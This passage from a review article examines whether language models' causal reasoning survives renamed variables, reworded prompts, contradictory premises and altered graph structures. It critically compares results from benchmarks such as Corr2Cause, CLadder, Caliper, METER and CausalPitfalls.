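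After the change of letters, RoBERTa-Large MNLI failed mostly on indirect causes. Its F1 fell from 93.94 to 45.45 on one of the two templates for indirect causes and from 96.55 to 29.41 on the other, while it stayed above 70 for the remaining four relations. The number of valid claims it recognised fell from 31 to 10 out of 33 on the first template, and from 28 to 5 out of 28 on the second. It hardly ever accepted invalid claims, so it had mostly switched to answering "no".

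One possible reason is that the model could no longer use the premise and gave the usual answer for that template instead. But claims about a common cause are valid only about 10% of the time, and the model did much better on those. Indirect causes also require following a path through a third variable, and the model may have relied on familiar letters for that step.

The paraphrases don't always preserve the original meaning. "B is a cause for A, but not a direct one" became "B influences A through some mediator(s)". If B affects A both directly and through a third variable, the first sentence is false and the second is true. The answer key stayed the same, so a perfect reasoner would lose marks on such items. This may account for part of the drop under paraphrase, but not for any of the drop under renaming, because changing the letters keeps each question exactly equivalent.

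The renaming result is therefore strong evidence that these classifiers had not learned a mechanism, but it concerns a particular kind of training. The models saw hundreds of thousands of questions in one set of templates, always with the letters A to F, and learned to give a label without writing any intermediate steps. The training did not penalise reliance on those letters. There is no special reason to expect a general model that has never trained on Corr2Cause to treat "A" differently from "Z", and if it reasons at length, it can first restate an unfamiliar sentence in a more familiar form. Only a test on that model can show whether it does so.

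### Models that write out their steps

Later researchers mostly tried to raise scores on Corr2Cause by making models work through an algorithm, usually the PC algorithm. It is named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, and it recovers as much of a causal graph as the independencies allow. It works as follows for the collider premise above.

1. Link every pair of variables: A–B, A–C and B–C.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent, with or without conditions. This removes A–B.
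3. Find pairs that have no link but share a neighbour. A and B share C, and they are independent without C being known, so both arrows point into C.
4. Orient any remaining links whose direction the first arrows settle. Here there are none.
5. Check the hypothesis against the result.

In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) turned this algorithm into eight questions, each with a few worked examples, and passed each answer on to the next question. PaLM 2, a Google model, reached an F1 of 64 with this method, up from 30 with ordinary worked examples. They then renamed the variables in the prompt's examples, or paraphrased the prompt, without changing the test items. Renaming did not lower F1, and paraphrasing lowered it only slightly.

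This is a milder test than the one the fine-tuned classifiers failed. A few examples in a prompt create a much weaker habit than hundreds of thousands of training items, and the prompt already supplied the method, so the model only had to carry out each step. Still, the test shows that the model could apply the same steps to a different set of letters.

Writing down the graph first also helps. In *Structured Thinking Matters*, Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) had Qwen3-32B list the variables and links in a fixed format before it answered, and F1 rose from 32.71 to 48.26. Most of the gain came from recall, which rose from 34% to 66%, while accuracy stayed at 78%.

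They also tried three notations for an undirected link with the smaller Qwen3-4B, a small change to the syntax of the model's own working. F1 ranged from 32.1 to 36.2. The recall figures are consistent with 30 correct out of 67 valid claims for the two weaker notations and 34 for the best, a difference of four claims that could easily be chance.

Models trained to reason at length did much better than the models of 2023. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 a single prompt that outlined the PC algorithm, then four prompts in sequence, one for each stage.

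| | F1, one prompt | F1, four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | 48.56 | 65.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1, full size | 64.57 | 79.83 |
| o3-mini | 66.28 | 83.83 |

With four prompts, o3-mini found the direct links perfectly and the colliders almost perfectly (F1 of 1.00 and 0.99). Most of its errors came in the last step, judging whether the hypothesis held in every remaining graph.

The same researchers also looked at about 100 problems in which LLaMA 3.3, a model without this kind of training, had made mistakes about direct links. The premise contained an average of 4.1 independence statements about each pair of variables that LLaMA judged correctly, and 2.9 about each pair that it got wrong. One such statement is enough to remove a link, so repetition shouldn't matter. LLaMA apparently responded to how often the text mentioned a fact, which is a surface regularity. However, the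 statements about the misjudged pairs also tended to involve longer lists of conditions. The 70B version of DeepSeek-R1, which is LLaMA 3.3 with further training on reasoning, made no mistakes on these problems and went back over the links repeatedly. The comparison favors DeepSeek-R1, because the researchers had picked problems that LLaMA got wrong.

Without fine-tuning on the task, o3-mini thus came within eleven points of the best fine-tuned classifier on the original items. Learned patterns specific to the templates can't easily explain this result, unless the questions, public since 2023, were in its training data. But Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar used only the original test items, so it remains unknown how close to 83.83 o3-mini would score if the letters were changed.

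Results from 2026 add little. Dai and colleagues report Corr2Cause scores of 32.3, 33.0 and 34.5 for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, close to the 32.71 that Sun and colleagues found. These are small open models, far behind the best systems of late 2026. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) extends the task to much larger problems, but its scores on the original task are hard to compare with the others. It describes a test set of 7,524 questions, many more than the original test set has. The original data has exactly that number of training questions with five variables.

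### When the form changes and the model reasons step by step

Writing out steps doesn't always make a model less dependent on form. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) studied this with grammar, where it is easy to build examples that fit two rules. In one task the model had to turn a statement into a yes/no question. In all eight prompt examples and in the in-distribution test items, moving either the main auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary to the front gave the right answer. In the out-of-distribution items, only moving the main auxiliary worked, as in "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", where the main auxiliary is the second one. A model that always moved the first auxiliary would score 100% on the first set and 0% on the second. The revision-course item is like the in-distribution items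 in the version where the course helps, since the raw and causal comparisons then agree.

Most models scored well in distribution, but their scores varied widely out of distribution. Adding a chain of thought that identified the parts of the sentence tended to raise in-distribution scores but not out-of-distribution scores. In a second task, which was to change verbs from past to present tense, a chain of thought written as program code did not change in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

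The harm was clearest in a third task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The test items came from HANS, a set designed to catch models that answer "yes" whenever the two sentences share their words or phrases. "The judge thanked the lawyer" has all its content words in common with "The judge was thanked by the lawyer", for example, but doesn't follow from it. With a chain of thought, accuracy on the items that don't follow fell for eight models out of ten:

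| Model | Without chain of thought | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 91% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 81% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 58% |
| CodeLlama | 69% | 79% |

Most models kept or improved their accuracy on items where the answer was "yes", so a tester who looked only at those items would have concluded that the chain of thought was harmless or helpful.

These tasks test grammar rather than causal reasoning, and the out-of-distribution items are new sentences with a different structure, not rewordings of the original ones. The models also imitated a format that the researchers wrote by hand, whereas o3-mini and its successors learned to produce their own reasoning through reinforcement learning. The finding doesn't predict that today's reasoning models will fail, but it does mean that better scores on the original items with a chain of thought are not evidence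 of better scores on reworded ones.

A small study of causal questions suggests the opposite. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, used diagrams from the philosophy of causation in which "neurons" stimulate or block one another. In one of them, C triggers D, which triggers E. C also blocks another route by which A would have triggered E. Most people call C a cause of E, even though E would have happened without it. They described nine such diagrams in text, reworded the descriptions, and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini to identify the causes. They report only small deviations, and replacing A and B with "Aness" and "Bness" changed nothing.

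With only nine diagrams, however, even a few changed answers are a sizeable share. Gemini gave one wrong and one partly wrong answer to reworded problems that it had previously answered correctly. The score of o3-mini could hardly fall, since it had answered only 2 of the full set of 25 diagrams entirely correctly. The rewording also gave away part of the answer. The original text avoided the word "cause" and used conditionals ("If C would occur at t1, D would occur at t2"), while the new version stated that C "causes D to occur". This easier wording could have hidden a drop in accuracy.

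Li and colleagues tested 18 more recent models on causal questions in the original wording and after GPT-5 had rewritten the context, and averaged accuracy over four kinds of task. Sixteen models did worse on the reworded questions, but the average loss was only 2.7 points. GPT-5.1 went from 70.8% to 69.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 69.7% to 64.7%, and Grok 4, with the largest loss, from 70.0% to 63.7%. DeepSeek-V3.1 gained slightly. The manual check left different numbers of questions in the two sets, so they don't match question by question. A difference of a point or two for a single model therefore means little, but a drop in 16 of the 18 models is harder to dismiss. The losses are still far smaller than the 39 points that RoBERTa-Large MNLI lost.

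A bigger change of form can lower an untrained model's score much more. Dai and colleagues translated causal problems from mathematical notation into Python functions that sample each variable after its causes and use meaningless variable names. An intervention becomes an input that overwrites the variable right after the function samples it. Qwen3-8B scored 35.4% on problems in notation and 16.1% on problems in code. It scored 19.8% on versions in ordinary prose, though those also gave the variables real-world meanings. The code contains everything needed for the answer, but the model has to recover the graph and the probabilities from the program before it can work on the causal question, so the lower score doesn't show which of the two steps went wrong.

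## Changing what the variables mean

A semantic shift gives the variables new meanings, so a model's knowledge of the original subject no longer helps or becomes misleading. The mildest version moves the problem to another familiar domain. A stronger version replaces the names with meaningless placeholders, and the strongest uses names that make the stated relation contradict common knowledge.

### Three strengths of change

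In the version of the revision-course item where the course helps, the adjusted pass rate is 55% with the course and 45% without it. The question is whether X increases the chance of Y, and the right answer is yes for every set of names given to X and Y.

| Change | Z | X | Y | Answer from recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Motivation | Revision course | Passing the exam | Yes |
| Another familiar domain | Sunny plot | Fertiliser | Flowering | Yes |
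| Placeholders | Z | X | Y | None |
| Contradiction | Regular exercise | Smoking | Healthy lungs | No |

A model with a causal reasoning mechanism should be equally accurate in all four rows. If it relies on recall, it should stay accurate for the fertiliser, fall to chance for the placeholders and drop below chance for smoking. A model that only compares the raw rates also answers "yes" every time, so only the other set of numbers, in which the course hurts, can identify it.

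With those other numbers, though, smoking lowers the chance of healthy lungs, which again matches common belief, so a model can answer correctly from recall. New names can therefore raise or lower the score of a model that relies on recall. A fair test uses each set of names both with data where the cause makes the outcome more likely and with data where it makes the outcome less likely.

Most models probably work out some answers and follow common belief on others. A model that works out a share c of the answers and follows belief on the rest scores 100% where belief is right. With placeholders it has to guess on the rest, so it scores c + (1 − c)/2, and where belief is wrong it scores only c. For c = 0.6 the three scores are 100%, 80% and 60%. Contradicting belief should therefore lower such a model's score about twice as much as using placeholders does, which makes it the more sensitive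 test. A model that always followed belief would score close to zero on contradictory yes/no items, so a score near 50% could mean either that the model guessed or that it worked out about half the answers.

### How Caliper replaces the names

Caliper, which Yu and Zhou released in June 2026, replaces meaningful variable names in CLadder questions with placeholders. It measures the lexical gap, which is accuracy with the meaningful names minus accuracy with the placeholders.

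1. The program looks up the English name of each variable in CLadder's own records and numbers the names X₁, X₂ and so on, in the order in which they appear in the text.
2. It adds plurals and other forms of each name, such as "wives" for "wife", and gives them the same placeholder.
3. It sorts the names from longest to shortest, so that it handles "tar deposit" before any shorter name contained in it.
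4. It replaces whole words, regardless of capital letters, and leaves numbers, causal connectives and function words alone.

A sound reasoner will answer both versions the same way only if the replacement preserves the graph, the probabilities, the query and the right answer.

The commonsense datasets CRASS and e-CARE have no list of variables, so the program labels each word's part of speech and replaces every noun and proper noun. It leaves verbs, adverbs and most other words unchanged.

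Yu and Zhou tested fourteen open-weight models. Five are small, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters: Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The other nine have between 70 billion and about a trillion parameters: Llama-3.3-70B, two Llama 4 models, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-Max, three versions of DeepSeek-V3, and Hermes-3-405B. They drew 500 questions at each of the three levels from CLadder's commonsense stories. The small models had the following average accuracy, in per cent.

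| Level | Original names | Placeholders | Lexical gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8 | 51.2 | −0.4 |
| Intervention | 61.8 | 54.2 | 7.6 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0 | 53.4 | 2.7 |

The gap on intervention questions was positive for all five models, and the raw difference understates it because guessing scores about 50%. It was widest for questions about the average treatment effect, where accuracy fell from 72.0% to 61.3%. Even a model that consistently used the shortcut Clarke and colleagues found, comparing the first two stated probabilities, would have lost no accuracy, because that comparison ignores the variable names.

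Yu and Zhou found no accuracy gap between original names and placeholders on association questions, and they take this as evidence that placeholders don't simply make every question harder. But the models scored 50.8% on those questions with the original names, which is near chance, so placeholders could hardly have lowered their accuracy. A second control has the same problem. Replacing the invented words in CLadder's nonsense stories with placeholders left average accuracy on intervention questions unchanged, but two of the five models gave the same answer to nearly all of those questions, and the other three scored near chance.

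The gap also varied by subject. It was 21.3 points for stories about vaccines, 16.7 for obesity and 12.1 for smoking, while stories about water had a gap of −8.8 points, meaning that placeholders helped. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models drew on strong beliefs about vaccines and smoking. This fits the recall hypothesis well, but they don't measure the strength of those beliefs separately. Some of the ranking is also hard to explain this way, because stories about candles and penguins tied for second place at 18.5 points, and it's not obvious that people hold strong causal beliefs about penguins.

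Larger models still showed the gap. The table shows average accuracy before and after replacement. The small-model averages for CRASS and e-CARE exclude Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same answer throughout.

| | CLadder, intervention | CRASS | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 61.8 → 54.2 | 74.8 → 47.8 | 68.3 → 57.2 |
| Large models | 64.2 → 57.5 | 91.6 → 62.0 | 81.1 → 63.0 |

The gap was positive in 39 of 40 combinations of model and question set. The exception was Hermes-3-405B on CLadder. Yu and Zhou report a probability of about 4 in 100 billion that so many gaps would be positive by chance, but their calculation assumes that the 40 results are independent. The results are not fully independent, because all the models answered the same questions and many belong to the same families. Even so, the direction of the effect is hard to doubt.

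### What the placeholders take away

The drops on CRASS and e-CARE are the largest and the least informative, because questions like the one about the copper block can't be answered properly without their nouns. The remaining verbs, such as "heats", still hint at the answer, which may be why accuracy on e-CARE stayed above 50%. Nobody tested people on the noun-free questions, so it's unknown how much a careful reader's accuracy would drop.

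Yu and Zhou found that models changed a right answer to a wrong one more often when the program had replaced more nouns. On e-CARE the rate rose from 20.9% for questions with at most two replaced nouns to 36.9% for those with eight or more. This could be because models rely on surface associations, but it could also be because each missing noun removes information that any reasoner needs. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loss. After a tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location tags in a question about eclipses, the model chose a wrong answer, but few people could choose correctly from wording such as "location 1 passes in front of location 2".

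CLadder questions should be immune to this objection, because their answers come from a stated causal model. In the examples that Yu and Zhou print, however, the replacement did more than rename variables. One original question gives these facts:

- Without assignment to a drug treatment, 30% of patients have freckles and 18% take all their assigned drugs.
- With assignment, 29% have freckles and 59% take the drugs.

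The question is whether taking the drugs increases the chance of freckles. Assignment raises the chance of taking the drugs by 41 points and lowers the chance of freckles by one point. If assignment can affect freckles only through the drugs, the drugs must lower the chance of freckles, so the answer is no.

In the placeholder version, freckles are X₃ in the facts but X₂ in the question, and X₂ elsewhere stands for the word "treatment", so the answer can't be calculated from the text. In another example, the facts still mention people who "drink coffee", but the question asks about "X₂ coffee", and X₂ appears nowhere else. *Vernier* (Yu, 2026), a follow-up, attributes the gap to models failing to use information they still hold. It includes an item that uses the same placeholder for a husband setting the alarm and for the alarm ringing.

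This happens because the program differs from the definition. As defined, Caliper generates the question again from the causal model, using new names. The program instead runs a search-and-replace on the finished English text, where several phrases may refer to the same variable.

None of the printed questions states its causal graph, either. If the models were given the questions in this form, they had to infer from the story that assignment affects freckles only through the drugs. English readers can infer this because the story resembles a medical trial. Placeholders weaken that clue, so the original names supply part of the causal structure, and even a sound reasoner would find the questions harder without them.

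Yu and Zhou acknowledge that the replacement sometimes produces awkward grammar. They argue that this can't be the main cause of the gap, because the gap is concentrated in certain subjects and disappears for nonsense words. But faulty replacement would probably produce the same pattern. Each story has its own variable names, so the faults would cluster by story, and invented single words are easy to replace cleanly. In the three printed examples, Qwen2.5-14B went from about 99% confidence in the right answer to between 53% and 55% in the wrong one. It is reasonable to be nearly undecided when the question is about a variable that the facts never mention.

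It would take a count of the damaged items, or a rerun with regenerated text, to say how much of the 7.6 points remains.

### Immediate answers and reasoned ones

Caliper's main results also come from models that could not write out their reasoning. For CLadder, the small models were scored on whether "Yes" or "No" had the higher probability as the first word of the answer, and the large models were told to output only the answer. Adjusting for a confounder takes several multiplications and additions, and a model that must answer immediately has to do all of this before producing its first word. Under those conditions, familiar names may be the best guide it has. The large models averaged 64.2% on the original intervention questions, while the recent reasoning models that Clarke and colleagues tested regularly scored above 90% on CLadder.

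Yu and Zhou also tested the five small models with a chain-of-thought prompt, CausalCoT. Average accuracy was 30.9% with the original names and 25.8% with placeholders, a gap of 5.1 points, compared with 7.0 for immediate answers on the same questions. The small difference between these gaps is weak evidence that reasoning barely helps, because the models could write only 256 tokens, perhaps 200 words, for all the stages of the prompt. On average, 48% of the outputs contained no usable answer, and for Qwen2.5-7B the figure was 70%. These outputs counted as wrong, which is why accuracy was so low. The scoring program also took the last "yes" or "no" anywhere in the text as the answer, which may not be a conclusion if the output was cut off.

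If missing answers were equally common in both versions, the models got about 59% of the answered questions right with the original names and 49% with placeholders, a wider gap than before correcting for them. If the placeholder versions led to longer working and more cut-off answers, the true gap is narrower. Yu and Zhou give only a combined rate of missing answers for the two versions, so this condition can't be used to confirm or rule out the objection.

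The two other prompts are more useful. A form with five fields, for which the models could write up to 512 tokens, reduced the gap to 3.8 points, mostly because accuracy on the original questions fell from 62.6% to 57.2%. Only 3.4% of outputs were unusable. Five solved examples in the prompt reduced the gap to 1.4 points, again mostly by lowering scores on the original questions. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the five models. With solved examples, it scored 72.2% on placeholder questions, compared with 64.0% on the original questions without them. The solved examples all used ordinary names, so this model could apply what they showed to unfamiliar symbols.

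Yu and Zhou also tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its gap was 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE, compared with averages of 6.7, 29.6 and about 18 for the large non-reasoning models. These figures are rough because about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's outputs had no usable answer, but they suggest that reasoning removes about half of the gap on CLadder. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and Caliper includes none of the leading closed models, so Caliper's results are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

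The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Yu and Zhou's claim that the models show "little evidence of structural causal reasoning". When open models answer CLadder's intervention questions immediately, the words in the story affect the answer. Part of that effect may come from damaged questions, and much of it may disappear when the model can reason before answering.

### Changing the rules of a familiar task

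Contradicting familiar facts avoids the problem of missing information, because every word keeps its meaning and only the stated facts are strange. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early test of this kind on eleven tasks, including arithmetic, programming, logic, chess and music. They treated a task as a function f_w that turns an input x into an output y under a set of assumptions w. They kept the task the same and changed w, whereas ordinary tests vary x.

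In ordinary arithmetic, 35 + 27 is 62. In base 9 each column holds at most 8, so 5 + 7 gives 3 with 1 to carry, and the sum is 63. The procedure of adding columns and carrying is the same, but memorised sums no longer help. In the chess task, knights and bishops swapped starting places, and the model had to say whether an opening was legal. For the logic task, the researchers rewrote premises to violate common sense, then asked the model whether a conclusion followed.

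A model might fail such a task because it overlooked the new rule, so the researchers added a simpler question under the same instructions, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. A model that answers correctly has understood the rule, so its errors on the main task need another explanation.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 mostly did better than chance under the altered rules but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that worked only in the usual conditions. These results fit a mixture of computing and recalling better than either alone. However, the models are from 2023, and none of the tasks was a causal problem like those in CLadder. An altered rule can also be harder in itself, as when people used to base 10 add more slowly in base 9 even though they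 know how carrying works.

Later work on logic found that the best models lose little when a conclusion is hard to believe. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested fourteen models on 160 syllogisms. One was "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk", which is valid although its conclusion is false. On average, the models scored 10.8 points lower when logic and belief disagreed. The loss was under 2 points for the strongest models and 46.9 for the worst. The average probably understates the effect of a real conflict, because half of the syllogisms used invented words such as "blargs". People have no beliefs about these words, but the researchers counted the conclusions as unbelievable and so put the valid arguments in the conflict group.

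### Knowledge conflicts in causal chains

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested this conflict in causal chains. They give the model one causal link and ask whether one event causes another, and the model has to supply any missing link from its own knowledge. They use four kinds of statement. The approximate accuracies below are for GPT-4o, with and without a chain of thought, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode.

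| Stated link | Example | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with prior knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does it cause infrastructure damage? | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts prior knowledge | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does it promote cactus growth? | About 50% |
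| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, near 100% for GPT-5 |

The most striking result in this group is that GPT-5 did no better than chance on contradictions, even though it reasons before answering and had no trouble with irrelevant statements. But the right answers to the contradictory items are disputable. The model has to assume that rain expands deserts, but the prompt doesn't rule out rain still watering the ground or rotting the roots of cacti, and it includes the line "Feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context". A careful reader could accept the premise and still answer "no", because the other effects of rain might outweigh it. CLadder prevents this with an instruction to imagine a world with no unmentioned factors.

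Pure recall also wouldn't produce a score of 50%. If each contradictory premise reverses the usual answer, a model that ignored the premises would score close to zero. Yamin and colleagues report that the answers switched between stored facts and stated ones. This is consistent with a model failing to suppress stored facts, but also with it failing to identify which of two readings of the question is intended.

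The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples with explanations. Accuracy rose to about 90% when the premise added something new, but only slightly when it contradicted prior knowledge. To find out why, they trained small networks from scratch on an artificial set of facts, so that earlier training to be factual could not interfere. The task resembled answering the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer correctly, a model must use the fact that the tower is in Paris but set aside the fact that Paris is in France.

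Fine-tuning first taught these networks a shortcut, to repeat the last thing named in the premise. This gives the right answer, Italy, in the Eiffel Tower example. It fails if the premise moves New York to Canada, which has no effect on the tower. The networks never did well on such irrelevant premises, although these made up a third of the fine-tuning examples. When the researchers instead mixed the same kind of question into the original training, accuracy approached 100% on every type. The networks could therefore learn to use a premise selectively, but not from late training on a narrow set of examples. The fine-tuned networks relied too much on the premise, which is the opposite of GPT-4o's error.

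### Labels that contradict the data

Sometimes the conflict lies between a name and a table of numbers. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, present CausalPitfalls, a test of statistical traps such as Simpson's paradox, the reversal within subgroups that made the revision course look helpful. As an illustration they generated data on a drink and its effect on health, with lifestyle and health awareness as confounders. They labelled the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar" and used data in which it was either beneficial or harmful. This is the balanced design that the smoking example calls for. The three models concluded:

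| Label | Effect in the data | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Beneficial | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |
| HealthPlus | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

GPT-4o and Gemini gave answers that matched the label every time. Claude called the drink beneficial in all four cases, regardless of the label or the data. Each model was right twice. If the test had only swapped the labels on the beneficial data, Claude would have had a perfect score and looked like the only model that reasons from evidence.

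The label test is only an illustration, because it used one scenario and three models that are now old. The full test has 75 questions and 75 datasets, each with more than 500 rows, and a grader awards points for handling the trap properly. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 40.7% of the points when it read the raw data directly and 43.0% when it could write and run code. Code helped more on the questions with the fewest hints, raising its score from 17.8% to 32.8%. Reading hundreds of rows is hard without a calculation tool, so the label test doesn't show whether models followed the drink's label because they preferred it or because they couldn't extract an effect from the numbers.

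### Staying with the given text

If models fall back on background knowledge, their mistakes on ordinary prose should include claims that the text doesn't support. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 4,145 short passages, each followed by three multiple-choice questions about what caused an event, what would follow from a new action, and what would have happened if something had gone differently. All three questions share a passage, so differences in how well models answer them can't come from differences in subject.

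The team kept a cause-effect pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and a large Qwen3 model all judged, without the passage, that the two events had no inherent causal link. This makes it difficult to answer from memory. Accuracy without examples in the prompt, in per cent, was:

| | Cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
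| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The best models almost matched people at finding a stated cause but were about 18 points behind on counterfactuals. Each wrong option belonged to a known type, so the team could classify the errors. When Gemini 3 Flash failed to find a cause, it most often chose a true but irrelevant detail from the passage (46% of errors). On counterfactuals, half of its errors were statements with no basis in the passage, and another 26% contradicted the passage or the question. It made over three times as many errors on counterfactuals as on finding causes. The number of unfounded statements it chose rose from about 120 to about 700, while the number of irrelevant details rose only from about 190 to 230.

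The researchers describe this as declining faithfulness to the context. The pattern fits a model that fills gaps with what usually happens. However, "what if" questions prompt a reader to go beyond the text, and the wrong options may be more tempting on those questions. People rarely chose the same wrong options, which counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out. When the team marked the relevant evidence in the prompt, accuracy on counterfactuals rose by only 4.6 points, so failure to locate the evidence can explain only a small part of the errors.

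METER does not repeat its passages with different names. It therefore measures how well models use a text, and the drop in performance from one level to the next is not a lexical gap.

### A comparison with people

The main contrary evidence comes from *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026). They gave more than 20 models eleven questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier psychological study. All the questions concern a collider, in which two independent causes, C₁ and C₂, have the same effect, E. The variables appear in stories about the economy, the weather or society, and each answer is a probability from 0 to 100.

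The models also received abstract versions, which used random ten-character strings as names, and overloaded versions, which added irrelevant sentences. Each model answered both directly and with a chain of thought, which makes eight conditions.

The stories don't give the strength of the causes, so no answer is simply right. The researchers instead looked for the assumptions that best explained each model's answers, using the formula

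P(E=1 | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

Here m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned causes the effect. With b = 0.1 and both strengths at 0.8, the effect has a probability of 10% without either cause, 82% with one and 96% with both. The average strength minus b, 0.7 in this example, measures how closely someone keeps to the stated rules. It equals 1 when the stated causes always produce the effect and nothing else does.

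Most models scored higher on this measure than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to 1. Most models also did better on a typical collider inference. When the effect has occurred, the second cause is more likely if the first is absent than if it is present, because a cause that is present already explains the effect. Someone who takes the rules as complete and gives each cause a 50% chance should judge the second cause 100% likely when the first is absent and 50% likely when it is present. The students' judgments in the two cases differed by only about 10 points, and most models' by much more. Unlike most models, the students also tended to treat the two causes as related, although they were described as independent in the story.

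In the stronger models, these patterns mostly held when the wording changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same judgments in all eight conditions. Irrelevant text weakened the collider inference in many models, and chain-of-thought reasoning largely restored it. The judgments of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, varied a good deal when it answered directly and much less when it reasoned first. Dettki and colleagues found no significant difference in any model's judgments for the mildest change, from one familiar domain to another. That test compared the overall spread of answers, so it could miss changes that cancelled out.

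Keeping to the stated rules isn't always better reasoning. Real effects usually have unmentioned causes, and the prompts didn't say whether to allow for them, so the students may have made a sensible assumption that the models did not. The study also has no human answers for the abstract and overloaded versions, so it can't show that models are less affected by those changes than people are.

A strong model's causal judgments hardly changed when random strings replaced the variable names, even without a chain of thought. This is evidence against the view that models need familiar words to reason about causes at all. The strings consistently named the same variables, unlike some of Caliper's placeholders, and the prompt spelled out each causal link. But no version of the task included a stated rule that contradicts a strong belief, as the rain and cactus question does, so a model whose judgments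 stayed steady here could still fail when a premise contradicts what it believes.

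## Changing the causal structure and the length of the reasoning

Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments stayed steady when the names changed, but they all concerned one graph, the three-variable collider. A model can be unaffected by names and still handle only the graph shapes that were common in its training data.

A model could answer causal questions by assuming that a variable causes every variable mentioned after it. This rule gives correct answers for "A causes B. B causes C.", and it still works if the variables are renamed or the chain is extended in the same order. If the second sentence becomes "C causes B", the rule still gives "yes" when asked whether A causes C, which is now wrong. Reversing one link therefore exposes the rule. Other structural changes lengthen the chain or add branches, and some tests of training methods use larger graphs or new program structures.

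A full test varies form and structure independently, which gives four groups of items: both familiar, only the form new, only the structure new, and both new. The last group is needed because a model may solve short problems with strange names and long problems with familiar names, yet fail on long problems with strange names.

### Networks trained on short chains

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on the single rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. They considered only causal models in which this rule always holds. The networks had 67 million parameters and started from scratch, so they had no earlier training to draw on. Each of about 175,000 training examples contained a list of the causal links among three to six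 variables with short random names, a question about whether one variable causes another, and the answer.

One training set contained only forward chains, written in causal order. A mixed set had 101,000 forward chains and 73,000 chains in which each link had a 50 per cent chance of pointing backward, which creates colliders and common causes. Some networks represented each word's position in the text with rotary encoding, a common method in current language models, and others had no explicit position information. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 50.

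| Training chains | Position encoding | Forward chains, 15 variables | Random reversals, 15 variables | Fully reversed, 6 variables | Long names, 6 variables | Branching, 12 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | None | 87 | 53 | 13 | 96 | – |
| Forward only | Rotary | 79 | 55 | 20 | 64 | 62 |
| Mixed | None | 70 | 76 | 91 | 99 | 66 |
| Mixed | Rotary | 78 | 75 | 98 | 49 | 71 |
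| GPT-4, no extra training | | 89 | 86 | 92 | 100 | 86 |

The networks trained only on forward chains handled chains more than twice as long as any in training, but they performed close to chance on chains with random reversals and far worse than chance on fully reversed ones. Full reversal is a syntactic shift because it keeps the causal structure and only changes the sentence order. For example, "Y causes X. Z causes Y." describes the ordinary chain Z → Y → X.

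The order-of-mention rule would fail in almost exactly this way. On a fully reversed chain, it gets only the pair in the first sentence right. If the questions cover all pairs equally, its accuracy is 33% with three variables, 17% with four, 10% with five and 7% with six. The forward-only network without position encoding scored 41%, 24%, 18% and 13% at those lengths. It had probably learned something close to this rule, so its 87% on long forward chains is poor evidence that it applied transitivity repeatedly.

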